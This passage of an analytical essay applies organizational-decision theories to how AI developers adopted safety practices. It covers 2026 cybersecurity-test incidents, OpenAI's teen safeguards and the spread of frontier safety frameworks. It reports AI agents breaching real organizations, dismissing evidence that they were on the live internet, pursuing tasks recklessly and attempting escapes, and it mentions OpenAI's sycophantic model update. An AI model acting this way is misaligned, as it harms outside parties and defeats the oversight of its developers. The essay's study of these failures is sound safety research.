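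OpenAI searched much more widely for fixes after July 19, when a security alert led it to the agents' activity. It built more isolated test environments and restricted internet access. It already used automated monitoring of models' written reasoning elsewhere, and now required it during tests and training. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests.

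OpenAI also made changes that addressed the symptom less directly. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for success, on its latest models intended for release. It found that 93% of the test tasks the agents had discussed among themselves were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. In response, it expanded training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

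Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. A contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models it was not. If that diagnosis is right, better-sealed environments and closer monitoring would fix most of the problem.

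Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it wrote that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs because it wanted to disclose quickly. The first diagnosis was also more convenient for a company that sells the models, but that can't fully explain why Anthropic made it, because Anthropic published the less flattering one itself.

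One detail from July closely resembles Dillon and Tinsley's near misses. The most recent of the three models had stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real, and Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When the company later reran the model from several points in the same episode, the attack continued in most runs, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been lucky. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model also stopped when it recognized that it had reached real companies. A single stop is weak evidence of what a model would do next time. Unlike airlines, AI developers can at least replay their near misses.

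Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests, strengthened the environments and built a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. The company asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state clearly what the model may attack, and to check that the task can be solved. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand.

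Anthropic's new pre-release tests include a simulation much like the incidents, in which the model faces a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that most worried the company, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate these incidents in its earlier testing and that other gaps probably remain.

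| Developer | Changes near the symptom | Changes further away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early July | Repaired the software service | None at that stage |
| OpenAI, after July 19 | Isolated test environments, restricted internet access, extended monitoring | Paused some training, rewarded safe stopping, rewrote escalation rules |
| Anthropic | Strengthened test environments, blocked escape attempts, set rules for testers | Paused and reviewed training environments, added tests for reckless behavior |
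| Meta | Began investigating the tester's configuration error | None in its first statement |
| Google | Worked with the tester on changes to its processes | None in its statement |

The table compares long reports with short press statements, so Meta and Google may have done more than it shows. In their public accounts, they attributed the problem to Irregular, the outside company whose environment was also involved in the Anthropic incidents. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. A small contractor is the kind of weak party that Cyert and March expected to bear the burden of a fix. Irregular's environment was faulty, but a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so part of the problem was in their coordination.

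According to the optimising account, repairing the environment first was the best use of time. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This account does not easily explain why OpenAI resumed testing in July before it knew how its agents had been behaving, since waiting a few days would have been a very small loss compared with what followed.

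### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behavior and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The review covered 141,006 test runs. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

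The speed of this review counts against the optimising account. The records had existed for up to three months, and Anthropic needed about two days to find the incidents once it looked. A developer that weighed effort against benefit would probably have checked at least a sample for unexpected internet access much earlier. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. OpenAI's disclosure explains why the search grew in July, because it made a breach look much more likely, but a check this quick would have been worth making even if the chance of finding anything was small.

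Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its scan overlooked the transcripts that contained it. The company found them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Working with an outside reviewer had kept the search going after the first review seemed complete. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and reports no further cases of similar or worse severity.

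Irregular helped inform other developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident in the same testing environment, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. OpenAI promised to review how it sets limits, monitoring and stopping rules for outside tests. Meta announced its incident on August 5. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its three May incidents until September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

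So one disclosure certainly led Anthropic to check its own records. For Meta and Google, the evidence shows only that a shared supplier told them. This fits Dahlin and Baum's interest in third parties, since Irregular could see that several customers had the same problem, while each customer could see only its own tests. But a developer that runs all its tests in-house has no supplier to warn it. In July, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that no rules requiring public disclosure were in force, so what one developer could learn from another depended largely on goodwill, contracts and the press.

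### OpenAI's measures for teenagers

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and it released them at the end of September. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

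In mid-September, on the day Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing, OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages and give those who appeared to be under 18 a more restrictive version. It began introducing age prediction widely in January 2026 and let adults prove their age if the system misclassified them.

The order fits problemistic search. Parental controls had long been familiar from game consoles and streaming services, and they addressed the most literal form of the complaint, that a child could use ChatGPT without a parent's knowledge. But they protect only teenagers whose families set them up. Age prediction took longer but covers more teenagers because it does not depend on a parent. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, which addressed the weakness it had admitted more directly.

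The lawsuits also influenced whom the new measures protected. Several of the wrongful-death suits filed that November concerned adults, whom parental controls and age prediction do not protect. A company that first asked which users were most at risk might have started with people in distress, whatever their age. Starting with teenagers is still defensible, since adults have a stronger claim to decide how they use a product. By late 2026, age prediction had been in use for months, but California's attorney general was accusing OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety.

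### Pressure from outside

Perhaps these companies were responding to lawyers, politicians and reporters, and internal safety measures had little to do with it. This objection is strongest for the teenage measures. OpenAI had not published any score for teenage safety that could have fallen below a target, and it announced important steps around the time of a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. Parental controls are also much easier to demonstrate to a judge than a change in how a model behaves after three hours of conversation, though such a change may protect more people.

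OpenAI was under similar pressure in the summer of 2026. Security researchers and executives demanded that the company share what it had learned and put proper guardrails in place (Fortune, 2026). A group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the breach (Claims Journal). This pressure may have strongly influenced some of OpenAI's later commitments.

Pressure can't explain everything, though. OpenAI began stopping the tests involved on July 19, two days before it told the public that its models were responsible. Anthropic searched for incidents that victims had not noticed and reporters had not asked about, although it may have expected someone to find them eventually. In Google's case, Irregular says it had fixed the known faults weeks before the newspaper story. Pressure seems to explain the timing of Google's public statement better than the timing of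 the repair.

The theory can still explain a change that follows a lawsuit if the lawsuit counts as a shortfall on another goal, such as avoiding liability. That is reasonable and fits Cyert and March's view that companies have several goals, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost any change follows disappointment about something. The two explanations do, however, imply different behavior after the incident. A company that is mainly answering critics can stop once they are satisfied, even if the harm continues, while one that is closing a safety gap should keep working until its own measurements improve, regardless of outside attention. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know which measurements the company was using before the incident.

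### When fixes should come, and how far they should reach

If developers mostly learn through problemistic search, they will adopt new safety practices in bursts after their own failures and, less reliably, after failures at similar companies. The first fixes will be close to where the harm appeared and will often extend a tool the company already has. Changes to training, authority or the pace of development will come later, usually because the first fix failed or an outsider kept pressing the issue. The search will slow once results recover or people get used to worse ones.

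Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 is a partial counterexample. In April, after deciding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic says it was responding to where the technology was heading, not to a breach, so forecasting can evidently start a search too. Its month-long freeze on changes to training environments, also in April, is a weaker counterexample because staff had already found faults there. The security work overlooked tests run by outside companies, which is where the summer's incidents occurred.

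A fair test of the timing has to allow for coincidence. If a developer has two well-known failures a year, far enough apart, the 90 days after each cover about half the calendar, so half of its new practices would fall in those periods by chance. To support the theory, the share must be well above half, and in a year with as many incidents as 2026 even a high share would prove little. Researchers would do better to compare quiet years, and to judge how closely each fix targets the symptom before checking when it was adopted. If developers often made expensive changes to prevent harms that neither they nor their competitors had yet experienced, the theory would be wrong about them.

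## The garbage can model: problems, solutions and decisions joined by timing

A fix sometimes exists before the failure that leads to its adoption, unlike in problemistic search, where an organization fails first and then looks for a fix. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning elsewhere in the company when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the breach gave it a reason to extend the monitoring to cybersecurity tests. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) treated this as normal. In its theory, problems, solutions and people reach an organization's decisions separately, and which of them meet depends heavily on timing.

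A choice opportunity is an occasion, such as a launch review or a hiring round, when people expect an organization to make a decision. Cohen and colleagues compared it to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The contents of a can depend on what people are producing, which other cans are available and how soon someone empties it.

The idea grew partly out of a search for a new dean at the University of California, Irvine, where March was the outgoing dean. Committee members mistook his silence about the applicants for disapproval. A professor who came to one meeting might be traveling during the next. None of the candidates got the job, and the head of the search committee became dean.

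### The three marks of an organized anarchy

The theory is about what Cohen and colleagues called organized anarchies, which have unclear preferences, unclear technology and changing participation.

Technology here means the methods an organization uses to turn effort into results. A technology is unclear when members don't understand why their methods work and proceed by trial and error. AI developers fit this description well. OpenAI worked out how a new training reward had probably made its model more sycophantic only after launching the April 2025 update, and Anthropic had to revise its first diagnosis of its 2026 security incidents.

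When an organization's goals are vague or contradictory, its preferences are unclear and it finds out what it wants by acting. The evidence for this is mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI worried that users were not connecting with a less flattering ChatGPT, which suggests that it had not known how much warmth it was willing to give up. But its target for daily users was clear.

People move in and out of decisions as other demands on their time change. For example, Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in April 2026, and at OpenAI one team noticed some of the agents' behavior in May and a different team handled the outage in July. Participation in launch approvals is probably more stable, since they tend to need the consent of the same few leaders.

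The garbage can model should apply better to safety, where people are often unsure which methods work, than to something like billing. However, Cohen and colleagues thought every organization has the features it describes some of the time, so finding them at an AI developer does not prove much.

### Four streams

The theory describes four streams in an organization: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. Problems include anything that demands attention, from a crisis in the news to a quarrel over status. Participants come and go, and anyone who joins one meeting has to leave another. Choice opportunities come up regularly because organizations must sign contracts and spend money. Organizations can also create them, for example by setting a launch date or promising to publish a policy.

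The stream of solutions is the most unusual part of the model. Cohen and colleagues wrote that a solution is somebody's product, and that a computer is "an answer actively looking for a question". A company discovers computers because someone is already selling them and suggests payroll as one use, not because it has trouble with its payroll. Similarly, once a team at an AI developer has built a tool for detecting deception, it has a reason to look for uses for the tool before anyone complains about deception.

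In the garbage can model, people may learn what the problem is from the solution on offer. Simon assumed that the problem comes first, as did Cyert and March.

### The simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned part of this theory into a computer program. It simulates ten decision makers over 20 periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, for a total of ten choices and 20 problems.

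Together, the decision makers have 5.5 units of energy to use in each period. The program multiplies this by a solution coefficient of 0.6, which stands for how easily the organization finds solutions. That leaves 3.3 effective units per period, or 66 over the whole run.

Each problem needs 1.1 units of energy under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate one and 3.3 under a heavy one. Solving all 20 therefore takes 22, 44 or 66 units, so in principle the organization always has enough energy. When it leaves problems unsolved, this is at least partly because of where and when people spent their energy.

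Three assumptions determine what happens:

- A choice needs as much energy as all the problems attached to it need together. Energy spent on a choice accumulates, and the choice goes through as soon as the total covers the need.
- In each period, every decision maker works on one choice. Out of the choices open to them, they pick the one that was closest to a decision at the end of the previous period.
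- Each problem attaches to one choice at most, and it too goes to the accessible choice that is closest to a decision.

A choice has a deficit of R − E, where R is the total need of its problems and E is the effective energy that people have spent on it so far. This is the deficit for a problem that stays where it is. A problem of size r that moves to another choice adds its own need there, so the deficit becomes r + R − E, where R and E are that choice's values before the move. A problem "moves" when the people worried about it start raising it somewhere else.

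The access structure determines which problems can enter which choices, and the decision structure determines which people can take part in them. Both come in three forms. In an unsegmented structure, like an open company meeting, any problem or person can enter any choice. In a hierarchical structure, like an executive committee, important choices admit only important problems or people. In a specialized structure, like a set of expert panels, each choice admits only two problems, or a single decision maker. Cohen and colleagues combined these structures with the three loads and three ways of dividing energy between senior and junior people. They ran all 81 combinations with four different orders of arrival, for 324 runs in total.

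A choice can end in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to the choice until they solve them. In a decision by oversight, they decide quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. In a decision by flight, problems delay a choice until they move to a more attractive one, and people then make the original choice without solving any of them. If some problems move and people solve the rest, the decision counts as a resolution.

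### A launch review, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a launch review for a new chatbot. Three people work on it, each with one unit of energy per period. With the coefficient of 0.6, they supply 1.8 effective units per period. Each problem needs 2.2 units. In the third period, the company opens a second choice, a planning meeting for the next version. The meeting starts with no problems and is open to everyone. The table compares a review that has two problems with one that has four.

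| | Two problems | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the review needs | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Energy spent after two periods | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Deficit a problem faces if it stays | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Deficit it faces if it moves | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Result of the launch review | Resolution in period 4 | Flight in period 3 |
| Result of the planning meeting | Oversight in period 3 | Receives all four problems |

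With two problems, the review is nearly finished and the problems stay there. The three people leave for the planning meeting because nothing prevents a decision there, and they approve the plan at once. In the fourth period they return to the review, bring the total to 5.4 units and solve both problems.

With four problems attached, the launch review still needs 5.2 units, and any one of the problems would be closer to a decision if it alone moved to the planning meeting. All four move there, and so do the three people. The launch review now has no problems attached, so the 3.6 units already spent are more than enough and the launch goes ahead. Everyone can say that the company will deal with the problems in the next version. But because all four problems moved at once, the planning meeting ends the period with a deficit of 7.0 units, which is larger than the 5.2 units at the review they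 left.

If the planning meeting had opened in the fifth period instead of the third, the review would have been close enough to completion to keep all four problems, and the same people would have solved them in the sixth. The problems and the people's ability would have been the same.

### What the simulation found

On average, the simulated organizations failed to make only 1.0 of their ten choices, but they left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. In other words, they were good at deciding things and bad at solving problems. Only 40% of choices resolved any problem, and the share varied with the load and the access structure:

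| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access gave the best results by this measure because problems could not move to other choices. But restricting access also increased problem latency, Cohen and colleagues' term for the time a problem spends recognized by someone in the organization but not attached to any choice. Sycophancy was close to a latent problem at OpenAI in April 2025, because employees were discussing it but the launch process had no test for it.

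In the garbage can model, important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. Among choices that came up early in hierarchical organizations, 86% of the important ones were made by flight or oversight, meaning without solving any problems, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. If companies work like this, a developer may settle fewer safety problems when it approves its flagship model than in a routine meeting about bugs.

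Problems that arrived late were also less likely to be solved. Under hierarchical access, the organizations solved 25% of the less important problems that arrived late and 44% to 48% of all the others. Decision makers and problems also tended to move together from choice to choice, so people would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different meetings.

Some of the percentages look fragile even before examining the program. Under unsegmented access, the share of choices that resolved problems fell from 38% to 4% as the load rose from light to moderate, then rose to 35% under a heavy load. Cohen and colleagues also applied the simulation to universities that run short of money. The simulated small, rich college solved problems with every decision in good times, with none in the early bad times and with every decision again later, which is surely more abrupt than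 the way real colleges change.

### A program at odds with its theory

Almost 30 years later, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the program in *Recycling the Garbage Can* and found that its agents move in lockstep. They judged this so far from the spirit of the theory that the simulation and the theory were incompatible.

The four-problem review shows how this happens. The same rule, applied to the same deficits, determines where every problem goes, so all four move together, and the people follow because their rule is nearly identical. When access is open to everyone, the streams therefore move as a block, although they were supposed to mix by chance. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, accept this criticism and explain its consequence. In the verbal theory, a hard problem can leave a meeting so that people can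 solve the easier ones that remain. When all the problems leave together, none remain to solve, so every flight leads to a decision that solves nothing. The people have left too, so in the example the launch review approves the chatbot with nobody present.

The program also has no stream of solutions. It uses the coefficient of 0.6 instead, which is the same for every problem and every choice. The simulation therefore does not test, and cannot support, the claim that solutions go looking for problems, which is probably the best-known part of the theory.

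The published code produces ten summary statistics, such as how many problems remain unsolved and how often people change choices, but it does not classify decisions as resolution, oversight or flight. Cohen and colleagues must have sorted the decisions in a separate step, using the detailed histories that the program can print. A choice that attracts neither problems nor people needs no energy and has received none, so the program counts it as made. The code also sets each new choice's energy requirement at 1.1 units before any problem has reached it, although under the verbal rules an empty choice needs none.

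Bendor and colleagues were just as critical of the verbal theory, which they considered too weak a foundation for scientific progress. They thought many of its problems had grown worse as March and Olsen developed it, and that only a fundamental overhaul could save it. According to Fioretti and Lomi, they also objected that the decision makers seem to have no interest in what they decide. This objection matters for AI developers, where people have resigned, leaked documents and tried to remove executives over safety.

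Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' rescue program was alien to the spirit of the work and relied on a narrow idea of what makes political science valuable. He argued that the simulation was designed to move people and problems in lockstep because members of organizations often do carry the same problems from one meeting to the next without solving them. That may be a fair description of many offices, but the simulation can't be evidence for the pattern if it was designed to produce it.

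### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi wrote a new version of the model that follows the verbal theory more closely. Participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities all move at random around a grid that represents the organization, and they interact only when they land on the same square. If a participant, a solution and an opportunity meet without a problem, the result is a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it if their combined ability is enough, given how good the solution is. Otherwise they are stuck until an opportunity carries a problem away.

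The rebuilt model reproduced five of the eight original results. Most decisions still solved no problems, harder problems made the organization less efficient, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, people kept meeting the same problems, and important choices were the least likely to solve problems. It did not support the claims that organizations solve important problems first, that the choices they fail to make are mostly the most and least important ones, or that the effects of hierarchy and specialization depend on each other in complicated ways.

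Participants kept meeting the same problems, which is the most impressive result because nothing in the new version forces people and problems to move together. In one set of runs, about 63% of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with about 13% of their encounters with opportunities and about 16% of those with solutions.

Other confirmations are less impressive. Fioretti and Lomi explain that most decisions in the model solve nothing simply because three things land on the same square more often than four do. But real meetings usually have agendas, and people attend because of the problems listed. The finding about important opportunities also arises because everyone can use the unimportant ones. That might be true of companies too, but it has little to do with timing.

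In the rebuilt version, restricting which problems can enter which choices also increased latency, as in the original. But contrary to the original finding, the restrictions did not reduce the number of unsolved problems. A developer that sends every safety issue to a specialist panel can therefore expect some issues to wait for a panel that will accept them, and it can't count on solving more of them.

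Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, found that the original model's behavior depends on its structure. With unsegmented access, decision makers stay together and the combinations don't change. In the hierarchical structure, different people and problems have different options, and decisions depend on timing. This makes the theory more relevant to large AI developers, whose executives, review boards and product teams are much closer to a hierarchy than to an open meeting. While showing the simulation to a manager, Inamizu realized that this group movement could be observed in the manager's firm, though a single firm is weak evidence.

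Bendor and Shotts later built their own models in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012). Behavior in these models can be quite chaotic in the short run, but its patterns depend in fairly intuitive ways on how much people disagree, what they attend to and how often they make mistakes. In one of the models, the order of events can affect the outcome only if people's preferences also do. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) instead treats problems, people and solutions as queues that the organization matches at random. Both approaches keep some role for chance but drop the lockstep.

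### People in a laboratory

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated decision makers with people. Sixty-four subjects, in groups of four, played ten rounds of a smaller version of the model with eight choices and 16 problems. Every subject could work on any choice, while problems had hierarchical access. Subjects saw how much energy each choice needed and how much their group had already spent on it. They were more likely to win a cash prize if their group solved more problems, so they had no reason to work against each other.

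| | People | Original rule | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Share by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

The groups decided by flight or oversight at nearly the same rate as under the original rule. But when subjects had at least two choices available, they picked the one closest to a decision only 57% of the time and the one furthest from a decision 34% of the time. The similar rates therefore don't show that people follow the rule.

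The experiment also tested only half of the model, because the subjects were people but the problems still moved between choices by rule. At a company, employees decide whether to drop a problem or take it to another meeting, and they may be more stubborn than the rule assumes. Takahashi (2023), in *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon*, offers some evidence about real firms, using questionnaires to look for situations in which decisions by flight occur. Japanese businesspeople at first denied that the phenomenon existed, but the surveys confirmed it. Even so, Takahashi allows that it may be interesting but unrelated to the garbage can model.

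The most useful result may be that simulated decision makers who followed the rule, always going to the choice closest to a decision, solved fewer than half as many problems as those who chose at random. In further simulations, groups solved more problems as more of their members consistently chose the hardest option. Knudsen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems in their version. The subjects did not improve over ten rounds, apparently because they kept confusing one another by changing what they worked on. An AI developer could apply this by assigning a few people to a hard safety problem until they finish it, whatever else comes up.

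### What is left of the theory

The simulated figures of 40%, 86% and 12.3 unsolved problems are not a good guide to AI companies, because they come from a program that moves its agents in a block and they change sharply with small changes in the settings. The lab result of 62% does not make them a better guide, because the problems in the lab moved by the same kind of rule.

The verbal claim about timing holds up better. A decision need not solve the problems that people brought to it, and whether it does can depend on which other decisions are open at the time. This remained true when Fioretti and Lomi removed the lockstep, and the critics' own models allow for it. But preferences also matter, and the original theory neglected them. A safety problem is less likely to be dropped from a launch review if someone in the room badly wants to solve it.

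Fioretti and Lomi (2010), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, found that postponing decisions and handing difficult problems to colleagues do not necessarily harm the organization. Ganz (2021), in *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process*, found in a model of legislatures that when policies' effects are very hard to predict, decentralized decisions with changing participation can work better than control by a single well-meaning ruler. Neither model was about dangerous technology, though. Postponing a fix does little harm if the fault is an annoying tone, but it could do great harm if the fault helps someone make a weapon.

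In the optimising account, a sensible company may leave a fault for the next version because fixing it a week before launch is expensive. From outside, this looks exactly like a decision by flight, but what happens next should differ. A company that postponed the problem for good reasons should solve it in the next version, or at least have an estimate of what waiting will cost, whereas a problem that just moved to a more convenient meeting will probably move again.

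Sycophancy at OpenAI is a small example. After the company withdrew its April 2025 update, part of the problem remained in the version it restored. GPT-5 arrived about three months later with a much lower sycophancy score, so the problem seems to have been postponed rather than carried from launch to launch indefinitely. But the public embarrassment in between makes it impossible to know whether OpenAI would have returned to the problem on its own. A company's internal list of known faults, showing when each was first raised and which launches have since gone ahead without fixing it, would be much better evidence.

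## Deadlines as occasions for adoption: the spread of frontier safety frameworks

In the garbage can model, luck largely determines which solutions are available when an organization has to make a decision. But some decisions have a date that everyone knows months ahead. A developer that has promised governments a safety policy by February needs something to publish, so anyone who has already written one has a large advantage. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains how this works in government, using a less random version of the garbage can model.

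### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three largely independent streams run through government. In the problem stream, officials learn of problems from statistics, complaints and disasters. In the policy stream, specialists write, criticize and recombine proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, changes of staff, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

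A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can get through because there is both a problem and a leadership willing to act. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law, while others open after a crash or an election. They close when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when news coverage shifts to something else, or when nobody has a proposal ready. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who bring a problem, a proposal and willing leaders together before the window closes. They put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

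One of his cases was the health maintenance organization, which provides medical care for a fixed, prepaid fee. In 1970, the Nixon administration was worried about the cost of health care and wanted its own initiative. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, proposed that it encourage this kind of prepaid practice, which had existed for decades.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, gives more recent examples. The US bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that drew heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Chatham House adds an international case, the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on refrigerant gases, which had been fully drafted years before governments agreed to it. But in all of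 these cases somebody used the prepared proposal. Nobody keeps a list of unused drafts, so the examples can't show how much preparation improves a proposal's chances.

Kingdon kept the garbage can model's separate streams and its emphasis on timing. The main change is that his entrepreneurs want a particular result and prepare for it, which partly answers the complaint that the garbage can's decision makers seem indifferent to the outcome. It also makes the theory easier to test, because it predicts that the winning proposal will be one that specialists have already worked over and that someone is pushing, rather than any solution that happens to be available.

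Companies have no elections, so the closest equivalent to Kingdon's political stream is what their leaders, staff, investors and customers will accept, together with pressure from governments. A chief executive can open a window for adopting a practice without assembling a majority, and can reverse the decision just as easily. Nonprofits and academics outside the company write many of the proposals in the policy stream. Governments can also open a window at many companies at once by setting a deadline. Outsiders rarely know when a company's leaders became willing to adopt a practice, but they can compare the deadline with the date on a published policy.

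### How one company's policy became a template

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to tighten its security and add filters before release.

ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, developed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". The team became METR later that year. Anthropic worked with the team and published the first such policy in September 2023, modeling its levels of safeguards on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

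In November 2023, the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and its own paper on good practice included "responsible capability scaling", which was essentially ARC Evals's idea. OpenAI replied that it was working on such a policy and published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul.

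At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

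This fits Kingdon's account well. Governments worried about what the next models might be able to do, and summit hosts need something for companies to sign. Three leading developers had already published such a policy, so it was easy to ask the others for one.

### Dates and deadlines

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with frameworks and checks their policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. The table below gives the date of each company's first framework and the nearest summit. The last column shows how many of the nine elements appear in the versions METR compared in December 2025.

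| Developer | First framework | Nearest summit | Elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Over six weeks after Bletchley | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Four days before Seoul | 9 |
| Naver | June 2024 | Four weeks after Seoul | 5 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Nearly two months after Seoul | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | A week before Paris | 9 |
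| G42 | February 2025 | Within days of Paris | 9 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Within days of Paris | 4 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Two days before Paris | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Within days of Paris | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Opening day of Paris | 6 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Around Paris | 5 |

Eight of the 12 frameworks appeared within a month of a summit, and Nvidia's probably did too. These windows around the three summits cover only about six of the 27 months between Anthropic's policy and METR's comparison, so we would expect two or three frameworks to fall within them by chance. The clustering is mostly due to Paris, the only one of the three that was a formal deadline for publishing a framework. No framework appeared within a month of Bletchley, where companies had to publish only an account of their existing practices.

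By METR's count, eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments still had no framework in December 2025, ten months after it was due. The eight included IBM and Mistral AI. xAI met the deadline by publishing a draft on the day of the summit, probably with the summit in mind. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

### Same headings, different contents

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine define capability thresholds. Only eight describe conditions for halting development, and seven commit to tests meant to reveal everything a model can do. The elements common to all 12 are also the ones a company can most easily promise without changing its plans.

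METR first drew up its list from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to score well. The frameworks of Meta, G42 and Microsoft also contain all nine elements, which is more informative because three companies with such different businesses would be unlikely to arrive at the same outline independently.

The frameworks' contents vary widely. Amazon will apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, and xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The thresholds for biological weapons are also defined differently. Anthropic's is based on help given to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI compares the help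 a novice would get with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. The same model could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, so if one company's model crossed its threshold and another's did not, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the first model was more dangerous or its threshold was lower.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, is concerned with malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

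Copying a template explains the shared outline better than it explains these differences. The companies could have copied the outline from one another or from the Seoul commitments, which specified thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping. A defender of the optimising account could say that similar dangers call for similar policies, and that each company sensibly adapted the details to its own products. That is a reasonable reading of Cohere's list, but it doesn't explain why so many companies took until the same week to find the right policy, or why their policies are most alike in the parts easiest to copy. A bounded developer with a deadline would take an outline that governments already accept and fill it in as far as the deadline requires.

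### The template becomes law

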